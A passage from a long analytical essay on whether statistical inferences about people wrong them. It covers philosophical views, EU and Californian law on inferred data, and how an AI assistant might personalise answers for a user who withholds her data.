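For the same total number of choices, the method needs less noise when more people each make fewer choices. With an ε of 3, it needed about a third as much noise when each person made five choices as when each made 50.

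The method also needs less noise because it excludes people whose choices would change the model very differently from most other people's. Some of them may have unusual tastes. Their choices would stay private, but the model would learn less about what people like them want and would base more of its predictions about them on the majority's tastes.

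## Whether an accurate inference can wrong the person it concerns

A firm can clearly wrong someone by using a correct prediction to harm her. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether making the prediction itself wrongs her, and whether the people whose data made it possible share the blame.

An example with four versions helps to separate these questions. Jill would rather go on holiday without her husband but has told nobody. She searches a travel site for a small spa town in March. Other customers agreed to answer the site's survey, and 80% of those who had made the same search said they would rather travel without their partner. The site predicts that Jill would too.

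In the unused version, the site stores this prediction, but nobody looks at it or acts on it. In the helpful version, the site shows her single rooms first, which saves her time. In the costly version, it charges her €20 more for a single room because it predicts she will pay. In the mistaken version, she wants to go with her husband, but the site shows her single rooms.

### Privacy as control

One common view is that privacy means control over information about oneself. Zuiderveen Borgesius lists it alongside two others, privacy as limited access to a private sphere and privacy as freedom from unreasonable constraints on building one's identity. If privacy is control, the site wrongs Jill as soon as it correctly predicts something about her, because she never chose to reveal it.

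*Don't Look* (Munch, 2021) summarises an objection to this view by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Someone who acquires an X-ray device that can see into your safe has taken away your control over who sees the contents, but he doesn't seem to violate your privacy until he uses it. Similarly, Jill lost control over her secret when the site finished its survey, before it had predicted anything about her.

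People also work things out about each other all the time, for example by noticing that a colleague has started to dress differently and guessing that he is in a new relationship. Nobody could control such guesses without controlling other people's thoughts. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor therefore claims only that people have a right to a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it leaves open how much control is reasonable when the evidence comes from strangers.

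### Inferences from information one may hold

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that people can give up a right to privacy only on purpose. In their example, an actress named Annabel posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not realising that it shows she has a rare disorder. A researcher, Brian, works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel gave up her right over the DNA but not over her illness, so Brian violates her privacy.

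They accept that Brian would infringe her right even by working it out privately, if he had reason to think she wanted to hide it. But they add that people have no duty to avoid inferences they can't help making, and that a good enough reason can justify an infringement. For instance, you might tell your family that your sister has lost her job so that they can support her. The travel site can't use the first excuse, because it chose to run the calculation.

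Their view also depends on what is being predicted. They think it is acceptable for researchers to predict from public tweets who has flu, since few people mind others knowing they have it. They object to Samaritans Radar, an app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014 to alert Twitter users when someone they followed seemed to be in distress. The charity withdrew it after nine days of public anger.

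In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends what he calls the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. He argues that if every step towards a conclusion is innocent, it is hard to see how the conclusion could violate a right.

He objects to Rumbold and Wilson's view with the example of Tim, a data scientist who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. Tim's neighbour Jones owns one and loves to talk about it, but wants to keep his politics private. Tim knows that he won't be able to stop himself from making the inference, so on Rumbold and Wilson's view he seems to have a duty to cover his ears. This is a good objection to placing such a duty on neighbours, but a weaker one to placing it on firms, which can decide not to run a model or can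 delete the result.

Mainz also discusses someone who has no Facebook account but whose friends post about their own politics. He thinks Facebook doesn't violate her right to privacy by inferring that she shares their views, because otherwise ordinary people would constantly violate each other's rights. He allows that Facebook might wrong her by using the inference to manipulate her vote, or might have obtained the list of her friends illegitimately.

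The main weakness of Mainz's argument is that innocent steps can add up to something objectionable. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that collected the locations attached to a person's public photos and tweets and mapped them. Each location was public, but together they showed where she lived, worked and spent her free time. Mainz could reply that only a stalker who used the map would do wrong, but many people would object to the map itself.

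Mainz's principle is also less permissive than it looks. In a footnote, he considers a doctor who asks a patient harmless-sounding questions because the doctor knows, and the patient doesn't, what the answers will reveal. Mainz suggests that if the patient would object, the doctor has obtained the answers by deception and the principle doesn't protect him. A travel site that asked customers for their favourite month because the answer predicts marital trouble would be in the same position.

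Munch compares an X-ray of a safe, which reveals what is in it, with a statistical inference, which supports only a degree of confidence. For example, if most people who make a certain search want to travel alone and Jill makes it, she probably wants to as well. Munch argues that the usual reasons for thinking the X-ray is wrong also apply to some statistical inferences. If the X-ray is wrong because it exposes the safe's owner to mistreatment, a reliable prediction may expose Jill just as much.

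The best reply is that the X-ray picture depends on what is in the safe, whereas the site's estimate would have been 80% even if Jill had wanted to go with her husband. The estimate is about people who make that search, just as the medical researchers' findings were about smokers in general. But this difference won't comfort Jill if someone acts on the estimate.

Under a further approach, contextual integrity, a flow of information is judged by whether it fits the norms of its setting. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* recommends this approach over rules that protect only certain types of data, because it also takes into account who shares the information and for what purpose. Its weakness is that new kinds of prediction have no settled norms, and a bad practice can start to seem normal as it becomes common. Norms also vary between groups. An Orthodox Jewish woman may regard a photograph of her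 uncovered hair as private in a village where nobody else would.

### When other people's consent decides

These arguments consider only Jill and the site. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, focus on the customers who answered the survey. They call the problem the "tyranny of the minority" because what a few people willingly disclose about themselves determines what others can infer about everyone who resembles them.

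The minority who answer can be very small. If 1,000 randomly chosen customers answered the survey, the typical error in the 80% figure would be about 1.3 percentage points, whether the site had 100,000 customers or 100 million. But volunteers are not a random sample. If people who wanted to travel alone were half as willing to answer as other customers, the survey would give 67% instead of 80%.

A deeper objection is that the volunteers disclosed information only about themselves. If Jill could stop them, she would be controlling their information to protect her own. The argument therefore shows that their consent can't replace hers, but not that the volunteers did anything wrong.

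*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) concerns predictions about third parties made from many people's data, even when that data is anonymous. In a summary of the article, Mühlhoff argues that the law should protect people against such predictions because they can lead to discrimination and exclusion. But a doctor who warns a smoker about cancer also applies other people's data to him. One solution would be to let researchers find the pattern but require permission to apply it to an individual. Most patients would give their doctor permission, while Jill might refuse the travel site.

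In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that firms collect data largely to learn how people relate to one another, so the law shouldn't treat data collection only as a matter between each person and the firm. In one of her examples, a man's uploaded tattoo photographs help the police identify someone with a similar tattoo as a gang member. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are fair to everyone they affect. But if most travellers liked the site's predictions, Jill could lose the vote and would then have no more say than before.

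### The four versions compared

None of these writers discusses Jill, but the table shows what their views seem to imply about her.

| View | Unused | Helpful | Costly | Mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over information | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nothing true has got out |
| Right over unintended disclosures | Infringement | Infringement, perhaps justified | Infringement | No private fact taken |
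| Inference Principle | No violation | No violation | Perhaps unfair, but not a privacy violation | No violation |
| Comparison with the X-ray | Wrong if an X-ray would be | Wrong if an X-ray would be | Wrong if an X-ray would be | Unclear |
| Contextual integrity | Depends on who has access | Probably fits a travel site | Probably breaks its norms | Probably fits, despite the error |
| Predictive privacy | A risk | Needs her permission | Wrong | Wrong if it disadvantages her |
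| Relational view | Little at stake | Acceptable if fair to others | Wrong if the pricing is unfair | Wrong if errors fall unfairly |

Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument applies equally to all four versions, since Jill's consent made no difference in any of them. The argument therefore can't explain why she would object to the higher price but perhaps not to the helpful search results.

The views differ most when the prediction is never used. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, an article in the California Law Review, accepts that information sitting in a database does not itself cause harm, but warns that a constantly updated profile is dangerous because strangers can use it with little effort. This suggests that Jill would have little to complain about if the site deleted the prediction at once. If the site kept it, an employee could look it up or a new owner could use it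 to set prices, and she would bear that risk without having agreed to it.

The mistaken version is awkward for any view that protects only true information. Munch asks whether someone loses privacy when others learn that a false statement about him is very probable. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief violates privacy. But if Jill's husband saw the single rooms on their shared computer, the false prediction could damage her marriage as much as a true one. A rule that covered only correct predictions would miss this wrong, whether or not it counts as a privacy violation.

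### What is different about preferences

Many of the philosophers' examples involve facts such as having kidney disease, which are true whether or not the person knows them. People have more authority over what they want than over facts like these. If Jill says she would like to go with her husband, others should normally act on that, even if they doubt it.

A site may have good reason to doubt Jill if she says she wants to travel with her partner. Suppose 100 customers make the same search as Jill, and 80 of them want to travel alone. If the site asked, a quarter of those 80 might be too embarrassed to admit it. Forty people would then say they wanted to go with their partner, and only half would mean it. But any of the other 20 may still have decided to put her marriage before her wish to get away. The site can predict what she would most enjoy without knowing which wish she wants it to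 act on. Using the prediction to help Jill is therefore clearly helpful only if she wants to act on the wish the site has found.

Sometimes there is no settled preference to predict. WACC's *Temporal selves under siege* describes privacy as a "right to becoming", which is close to the idea of privacy as freedom to build one's identity. Suppose 100 customers of a travel site haven't decided how to travel, and half would choose to go alone if left to themselves. The site predicts that all 100 will go alone and shows them only single rooms. If 70 then do, its accuracy has risen from 50% to 70%, though it has learned nothing about them. High accuracy can't show that a system respected people's preferences if the system helped form them.

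People may also object to being judged as members of a group. *What it means to respect individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) defends the view that judging someone purely from group statistics fails to respect her individuality. This complaint doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. The site had the same evidence about the 80 customers it got right as about the 20 it got wrong, and it treated them all alike, so if it failed to respect the 20, it also failed to respect the 80.

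Critics reply that there is no basic difference between statistical and individual evidence. Even if a friend of Jill's told the site what she wanted, the site would have to rely on how often friends are right. Respect for individuality can also conflict with privacy, because the site would need to know more about Jill to treat her as an individual. It could avoid both problems by showing everyone the same list and letting them choose a filter.

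Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, compares privacy violations with discrimination. On her view, knowing or believing something about a person can wrong that person if it relies on the wrong kind of reason. This might explain why a prediction from Jill's gender seems worse than an equally accurate one from her search. It is less clear how the view applies to a search that mostly women make.

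An inference about a group can harm it even if nobody makes a prediction about any particular member. *Privacy by proxy*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of an AI system that infers a health risk for people in one ZIP code. Residents who never used the system could face stigma, and current law gives the neighbourhood no privacy right of its own.

### Whether people who share data wrong others

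In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz describe identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is at risk of heart disease and posts the news online. Carl is furious. He had taken a similar test years earlier but told nobody, because the result would also have revealed Peter's risk.

Munch and Mainz don't decide which twin is right, but they argue that even if Peter wronged Carl, the lesson doesn't apply to most other data, because a duty is fair only if people can find out what it requires of them. In another example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly. He avoids mentioning his brother's health, but the friend has read many medical papers and works out what is wrong. Miles couldn't have known what his friend would infer, so it would be unfair to blame him. If he had kept quiet to be safe, he might have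 given up a friend's support needlessly.

They also argue from fairness. Suppose that people who post about themselves keep their rights over anything others infer from the post, because they couldn't foresee those inferences. It would then be unfair to hold them responsible for unforeseeable inferences about someone else. Genes are an exception because it is common knowledge that relatives share them, which makes inferences about relatives foreseeable.

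This exception could grow as people learn more about prediction. Munch and Mainz accept that clear notices from companies could make some inferences foreseeable, though they doubt this will happen soon. They also accept that it may be wrong to knowingly give data to a company that will misuse it, but they would call this contributing to a wrong rather than violating someone's privacy. One person's contribution is usually tiny, such as a single rater's choices or one census record. Someone who uploads a friend's phone number has a clearer duty to ask first, because he is handing over the friend's own information.

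Munch and Mainz suggest that the duty may instead fall on the companies that exploit these inferences, or on society as a whole to regulate them. In the legal article *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015), Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel also support a collective approach. They argue that someone who is careless with her data also exposes other people. If everyone considers only their own interests, there will be too little privacy, even if they all value it equally. They draw hope from experiments in which people contribute more to shared goods than self-interest would predict, especially when they can talk to each other or punish those who don't contribute.

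Protection from inference may be harder to maintain than the goods in those experiments. Even if 999,000 of a site's million customers refused to answer a survey, the remaining 1,000 could reveal the pattern. Also, not everyone wants this protection, since some people get better services or lower prices because of what others disclose.

Omri Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2019) compares industrial pollution with the harm that people's data does to others and to public institutions. He considers similar remedies, including limits on data collection, taxes, and liability for harm. Unlike most pollution, however, data can also benefit others, such as when one patient's data helps save another's life.

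### What a veto would cost

Letting everyone affected by an inference forbid it would give the most complete protection, but it would make much medical research impossible. Suppose a study of volunteers could show that a common drug is dangerous for people with a certain gene, and a million people carry it. A single objection would stop the study, and the other carriers would go on taking the drug. If each carrier independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, the study would go ahead 37% of the time. If the chance were one in 100,000, it would go ahead about once in 22,000 attempts.

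A weaker rule would let people withdraw only their own records. This can also cause harm if those who withdraw differ from those who stay. Suppose 20 of 200 patients in a study suffer a side effect, and half of them withdraw their records out of embarrassment. The researchers would then see 10 cases among 190 patients and put the risk at 5.3% instead of 10%. Future patients would then accept a treatment that was riskier than they thought.

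Other people would lose much less if each person could veto only predictions about themselves. Jill could forbid the travel site to use her searches to predict what she wants, and the site could still use the survey to serve everyone else. A smoker could ask his doctor not to estimate his risk of cancer, and other smokers would still benefit from the research. The case for a veto is weaker when the prediction protects other people, as when a hospital wants to estimate whether a visitor has an infectious disease.

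## What European and Californian law says about inferred data

In 2018, Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests and name any spouse, cohabitee or partner. The state ethics commission published most of each declaration online. OT, the director of an environmental organisation, did not file one. When the commission found that he had broken the law, he went to court, arguing that publication would violate his privacy and that of the people he had to name. The case led to *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts.

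Lithuanian law already kept data about a person's sex life out of the published version. But a reader who sees that a man's partner has a man's name can usually infer that he is attracted to men, even though the name itself is not data about his sex life. The GDPR bans processing "special categories" of data, including data on health, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Lithuanian court asked whether this ban covers data that reveal someone's sexual orientation only indirectly.

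The GDPR refers to data "revealing" political opinions but to data "concerning" sexual orientation, which could suggest that the link to sexual orientation must be more direct. The Court of Justice rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR elsewhere defines data concerning health as data that reveal something about a person's health. It held that publishing data liable to indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. It also held that Lithuania could not publish the names of partners and close relatives in such declarations, although publishing a partner's business interests without the name might be justified.

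Publishing the partner's name alongside the official's can reveal the sexual orientation of both people. Even if the official had agreed to publication, the partner would not have consented. The Court noted that the other people named were not public decision-makers, so the reasons for publishing an official's interests applied less strongly to them. Inferring orientation from names also uses a little population data, since readers know from other people which names men usually have.

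A partner's name is much stronger evidence than most of the clues in earlier sections. The Court has not said how probable an inference must be for the ban to apply. In 2024, it applied the ban to orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy, even though customers might be buying for someone else. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the Court's rulings as covering any data from which someone could infer a protected characteristic. Taken literally, that reading would include liking Britney Spears on Facebook, and firms would need explicit consent or another exception to keep almost any record of people's tastes.

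### What Californians may see

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), consumers can ask a business for the personal information it has collected about them. A member of the state assembly asked whether this includes inferences the business generates internally, such as "married" or "likely voter", and the California Attorney General concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) that it does. Such opinions don't bind the courts, but courts usually give them weight.

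A business has to disclose an inference only if it meets two conditions. The business must have drawn it from the types of information listed in the Act, which include purchases, searches, locations and other inferences. It must also use the inference to build a profile of the consumer, which the Attorney General takes to mean predicting something about her. A business that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it doesn't have to disclose the postcode. If the business does build a profile, the same rule applies whether the underlying facts came from the customer, a data broker or a public register.

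The opinion relies partly on the difference between "about" and "from". Consumers may see information that a business has collected "about" them, including the business's own conclusions, but the right to delete covers only information collected "from" them. Suppose Alice's supermarket had linked her purchases to her payment card and labelled her as pregnant. She could see the label and ask the shop to delete its records of her purchases, but on a literal reading she couldn't make it delete the label.

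The right to see inferences also has exceptions. A business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, so it can keep its algorithm private, but it must normally disclose the inferences it has made about the person asking. If it claims that an inference is a trade secret, it must prove this with more than a blanket assertion. The Act doesn't apply to government bodies or nonprofits, and it has separate exceptions for some medical and credit records.

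The Act also exempts aggregate and deidentified information. The pattern the supermarket learned from its loyalty members as a group is aggregate information, because it doesn't identify any of them. Alice could therefore learn that the supermarket thought she was pregnant, but she would have no right to see the pattern behind that conclusion.

### From a survey to a price

In the costly version of Jill's story, a travel site uses a survey of other customers to predict that she wants to travel alone and charges her €20 more for a single room. The table shows who has rights at each step under the two laws.

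| Step | Survey respondents | Jill under the GDPR | Jill under Californian law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The site collects the survey answers | Rights over their own answers | None | None |
| It trains a model on them | Rights over their own answers, and perhaps over the model | None | None |
| Jill makes a search | None | Access, deletion and often objection; consent if the site relies on it | Notice, access, deletion and a right to stop the sale of her data |
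| The site predicts what she wants | None | Access, correction, deletion and often objection; extra protection if the prediction is sensitive | Access and correction; deletion is doubtful |
| It raises her price | None | Explanation and human review if the decision is fully automated and significant | Explanation and usually an opt-out, but only for listed types of decision |

The respondents' rights are also limited. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Another is the firm's "legitimate interests", if people's own interests don't outweigh them. Californian law mostly requires firms to notify people and let them opt out of certain uses, rather than ask permission first. Deleting one respondent's answer would also barely change what the site had learned.

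The respondents may also have a claim over the trained model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data may contain personal data if someone could extract it. However, a model that stored only the survey's 80% figure would contain no personal data, so nobody would have any of the rights in the table over the pattern that makes Jill predictable.

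The GDPR lets Jill stop the site from using her data, including her search, for direct marketing or related profiling, and the site can't refuse. If the site uses her data for something else on the basis of its legitimate interests, she can object, but it can continue if it has compelling grounds. She has no right to object if it needs the data to perform a contract with her. Her right to stop marketing comes close to the personal veto discussed in the previous section. But neither the GDPR nor the Californian law gives her the veto that Sun analyses, which covers the use of other people's records to set her price.

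Jill's right to correct a prediction also depends on how the site stores it. If the site records "wants to travel alone" and Jill wants to go with her husband, the record is wrong and she can ask for a correction. If it records "80% likely to want to travel alone", the site can reply that the figure is accurate for people who made the same search. She could add that she is one of the other 20%, but she would have to tell the site what she wants.

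The GDPR has special rules for fully automated decisions, but only for those with legal or similarly significant effects. Charging someone an extra €20 for a hotel room would probably not qualify. When a firm makes a decision that does qualify because it is necessary for a contract or because the person has explicitly consented, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

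### Explaining a credit score

The Court of Justice considered a more serious decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

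One company had made the prediction and another had acted on it, so each might have denied making an automated decision. The Court had addressed this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

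In CK's case, the Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet this requirement by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

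Suppose 12% of past customers in CK's district had failed to pay their bills, compared with 4% elsewhere. The company could tell her that she would have been accepted at a different address. She would then know that her address had counted against her, but not whether the 12% figure was correct, because that depends on other customers' records.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving CK a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a 12-month period, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets, it must give that information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not automatically deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge or regulator can therefore check a comparison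 with other people even if the person affected never sees those people's records.

This remedy helps CK challenge the decision, but it gives her no right to prevent the comparison. CK had a reason to ask for an explanation because the operator had turned her down, but Jill might never learn that another customer had paid €20 less.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions came into force in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must give notice before using the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. It must usually let people opt out, but can sometimes offer an appeal to a human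 reviewer instead.

The list does not include the price of Jill's hotel room. An earlier draft would also have let people opt out of profiling for behavioural advertising and of having their data used to train certain automated systems, but the agency dropped both proposals. The training opt-out would have covered only a person's own data, so Jill could not have used it to stop the site from learning from its survey.

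The definition of personal data is in dispute in the EU. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under the proposal, information about a person would not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying her, even if another company could. The Commission presented the package as a way to save businesses money, and *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports promised savings of €5 billion by 2029.

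Suppose the travel site replaced Jill's name with a code and sent her search to an analytics firm, which returned a prediction. If the firm couldn't identify her, the data it held might not be personal data under the proposed definition, in which case she could not ask the firm for access to the data or object to its use. She would keep her rights against the travel site, which could still link the prediction to her.

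The Court of Justice had already ruled in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them, so the change would be smaller than it appears. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

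In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed to keep the existing definition and to add standards for replacing names with codes. Their position would also let companies train AI on some sensitive data, with safeguards, and would clarify the legal grounds for training on personal data in general. The campaign group noyb attacked this part of the agreement in *AI* (2026) as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Swedish business federation, by contrast, accused the member states of backing away from simplification in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

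The European Parliament had not agreed on its position by late October, so negotiations on a final text could not yet begin. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, the existing definition remains in force.

Of the two disputed changes, a narrower definition could take away some of the rights Jill has once she makes a search. Easier AI training would affect the steps at which she already has no rights, by letting companies learn more patterns from other people's data that they could then apply to her.

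The package could also make it harder for people to find out what companies predict about them. A European Trade Union Institute study, described in an article listed in *Digitaler Omnibus*, concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Access to their data can help people challenge a company's decisions, and Uber drivers have used data requests to defend their rights at work.

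### A right to reasonable inferences

Most of the rights in the table help Jill only if she knows about the prediction and takes action. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls this approach empowerment and contrasts it with rules that protect people even if they click "I agree" on everything they see. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right that combines the two approaches. They argued that European law gave people less control over what companies infer about them than over the data people provide themselves.

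Their proposal would apply to high-risk inferences, including those that threaten a person's privacy or reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but companies use for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could later challenge an inference she thought unreasonable.

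The travel site would struggle to justify the higher price, because even if its survey was sound, it would have to explain why a guess about Jill's marriage is an acceptable reason to charge her more. It could more easily defend showing single rooms first. The proposal can therefore treat two uses of the same prediction differently, which a rule based only on accuracy could not. But it might not cover the site, since a hotel price may not count as an important decision. Jill would then have to show that the guess threatened her privacy or reputation.

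The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly, keep it accurate and collect it for specified purposes, and the rulings of 2022 and 2025 have strengthened the protection of inferences since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote. But these rules don't generally require a company to justify a particular inference to the person concerned before using it. The right to an explanation applies only to significant automated decisions, and it covers how a company reached a result, not whether the company should have drawn the inference.

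Deciding what counts as reliable is harder. If 12% of people in a district fail to pay their bills, a lender that predicts default for every resident will be wrong 88% of the time. But the 12% estimate may still be accurate, and the lender may have good reason to use it. A regulator would have to check whether the stated probabilities match actual outcomes, not whether most people given a label fit it. It would also have to decide how much risk justifies refusing a loan, which is not a statistical question.

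The requirement could also lead companies to collect more data. To prove that its predictions are reliable, the travel site would need to ask a sample of customers whether they wanted to travel alone. To prove that the predictions are equally reliable for gay and straight customers, it would also need to know their sexual orientation, which is special category data. Companies could also object that justifying their inferences would expose trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt recognised. Under the later ruling in CK's case, a court or regulator could examine the secret material without making it public.

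The right would be less help to someone who objects to being predicted at all. If the site used a sound survey to show Jill single rooms first, a regulator might well find the inference reasonable, even though she never agreed to it and would rather the site didn't know. Her existing right to object to profiling for direct marketing would help her more, because the site would have to stop whether or not its inference was reasonable.

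## Choices for an assistant whose user withholds her data

The law leaves many of these choices to the systems' designers. Suppose a million users of an AI assistant let the company learn from their chats, but one user, Kira, has opted out of training and switched off memory. She still wants useful answers. The table compares five things the designer could do.

| Design | What it learns about her | Whose data it uses | How well it serves her | If her tastes are unusual | What she can refuse |
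| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve the average | Nothing | Other users' | Fairly well, for most people | Badly, and the company can't tell | Nothing, short of leaving |
| Assume her group's tastes | What people like her tend to want | Her group's | Little better than the average | Badly if she differs from her group | Facts such as her age, but hardly her name or way of writing |
| Ask a few questions | Her answers and what they imply | Hers and earlier users' | Somewhat better | Better, if the questions reach those tastes | Any question |
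| Infer silently from the conversation | Possibly a lot, including things she never meant to reveal | Her messages and other people's text | Uncertain | Depends on what she happens to mention | Storage and reuse, if the company allows it |
| Let her run it on her own records | Whatever she loads | Hers, with a model trained on other people's text | Promising in one small test | Well, if her records show them | Any record she holds, but not what the model already knows |

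### How much the average costs her

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a system trained on everyone's pooled choices serves an average user who may not exist. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, and opinion also splits 60/40 on formality and on length. If these tastes are unrelated, only 22% of people agree with the majority on all three. Gârbacea therefore recommends personalised alignment, which fits a system's behaviour to each user's preferences and not only to an average.

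The evidence that this helps is weaker than the argument suggests. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with reward features and split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Their data came from 200 people, who each made about 225 choices between AI answers. The full model predicted 67% of new choices correctly, compared with 64% for the general-purpose reward model they started from. Deleting the personal part changed the full model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

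The researchers then treated 60 people as newcomers. Predictions were about 1.2 percentage points worse when adapted to five of a newcomer's choices than when based on the shared part alone, and even with 50 choices they were no better. A second data set, PRISM, also showed no reliable benefit from the personal part.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With invented users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 percentage points. Real people's tastes may differ less than those of the invented users. But Eldagla and colleagues scored answers using the internal representations of a reward model built to judge what people in general like, and those representations may leave out some of what people disagree about.

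*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, since some studies find that models without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones. But the volunteers in Shenfeld's experiment usually preferred tailored answers. Answers based on average preferences probably serve a user with common tastes reasonably well, and Kira can still ask for a shorter answer when she wants one. Gârbacea counts having to repeat such requests as a drawback, but Kira might accept it.

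Kira loses more by withholding her data if her tastes are rare, like those of the minority users whom a single score served badly in tests by Zhao and colleagues. On PRISM, however, *P-GenRM*'s accuracy was 65.2% when every group of users counted equally and 65.3% when every choice did, so small groups did about as well as large ones. Both results can hold if PRISM users mostly want the same things, as the study of shared and personal weights suggests. The company can't tell whether Kira's tastes are rare, because she withholds the data that would show it.

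### Guessing from her group

A designer might try to improve on the average by using Kira's age, education or country. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey as 1,000 real respondents would. Giving the models a demographic profile improved the match for five of the seven. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with a person's answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. As with Gina and Hal, this correlation is across questions, so a model can score well just by giving high answers to the questions that usually get them.

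The profiles also pulled predictions towards the typical answers of each person's group. In the five models where this effect was clearest, between 55% and 83% of people had predicted answers that were closer to their group's typical answers than their real answers were. When the researchers replaced the predictions with the answers of another real person from the same group, the figure was about 50%.

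A high figure can be reasonable. If a model has only someone's group to go on, the group's typical answer may be its best guess, and a model that always gave that answer would score close to 100%. The problem is treating the guess as knowledge about the individual. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked a language model for plausible ranges around its estimates of a user's preferences, the ranges were too narrow by a factor of about 16. An assistant that relied on those ranges would be slow to revise its estimates when Kira's own choices contradicted them.

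The guess also depends on how the model learns which group she belongs to. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's background, such as a name or an explicit statement, and found that the choice of signal substantially changed the responses. This design seems the hardest of the five to justify for Kira, because it exposes her to stereotypes for a small and unreliable gain.

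### Asking and listening

Asking the user works better if the assistant knows what to ask. In an example from Bose and colleagues, a physical therapist seeking advice on lower back pain wants anatomical detail, while a patient with no medical background wants plain instructions. In their tests with simulated users, asking five well-chosen questions worked somewhat better than relying on the average user's preferences. When a language model chose the questions without data on earlier users' preferences, the score was only 18 to 31 out of 100, far worse than relying on the average and asking nothing.

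Training a model by trial and error to ask questions did not solve this. In one medical task, such a model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything the users cared about. An assistant that asks everyone the same questions is least likely to discover unusual preferences.

Kira can decline any question, and the designer can use the average answer instead. But the answers she does give also reveal preferences she was never asked about, through correlations learned from earlier users. Her permission to ask one question doesn't cover those inferences. The designer could show her the completed profile, including the inferred preferences, and let her correct or delete any part of it.

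Silent inference gives her no such opportunity. It might rely less on stereotypes, since a conversation contains more than a list of demographic facts. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the demographic profiles with chat histories, the share of people for whom GPT-5.1's predictions were pulled towards their group's typical answers fell from 81% to 32%. But its predictions were slightly less accurate than those it made with no information about the person. A language model wrote the chats while playing someone with the same demographic profile, so they may have contained little about individual values. In 80 real conversations, the pull towards the group weakened in three of the four models tested.

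An assistant has to read Kira's message to answer it, and she would probably want it to notice whether she writes like a beginner or an expert. She has more reason to object if it stores that conclusion or uses it for something else. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were least comfortable with intrusive inferences they hadn't expected. When a user withholds her data, an assistant could sensibly adapt to the current conversation, store nothing afterwards, and ask before inferring anything sensitive.

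### Running it herself

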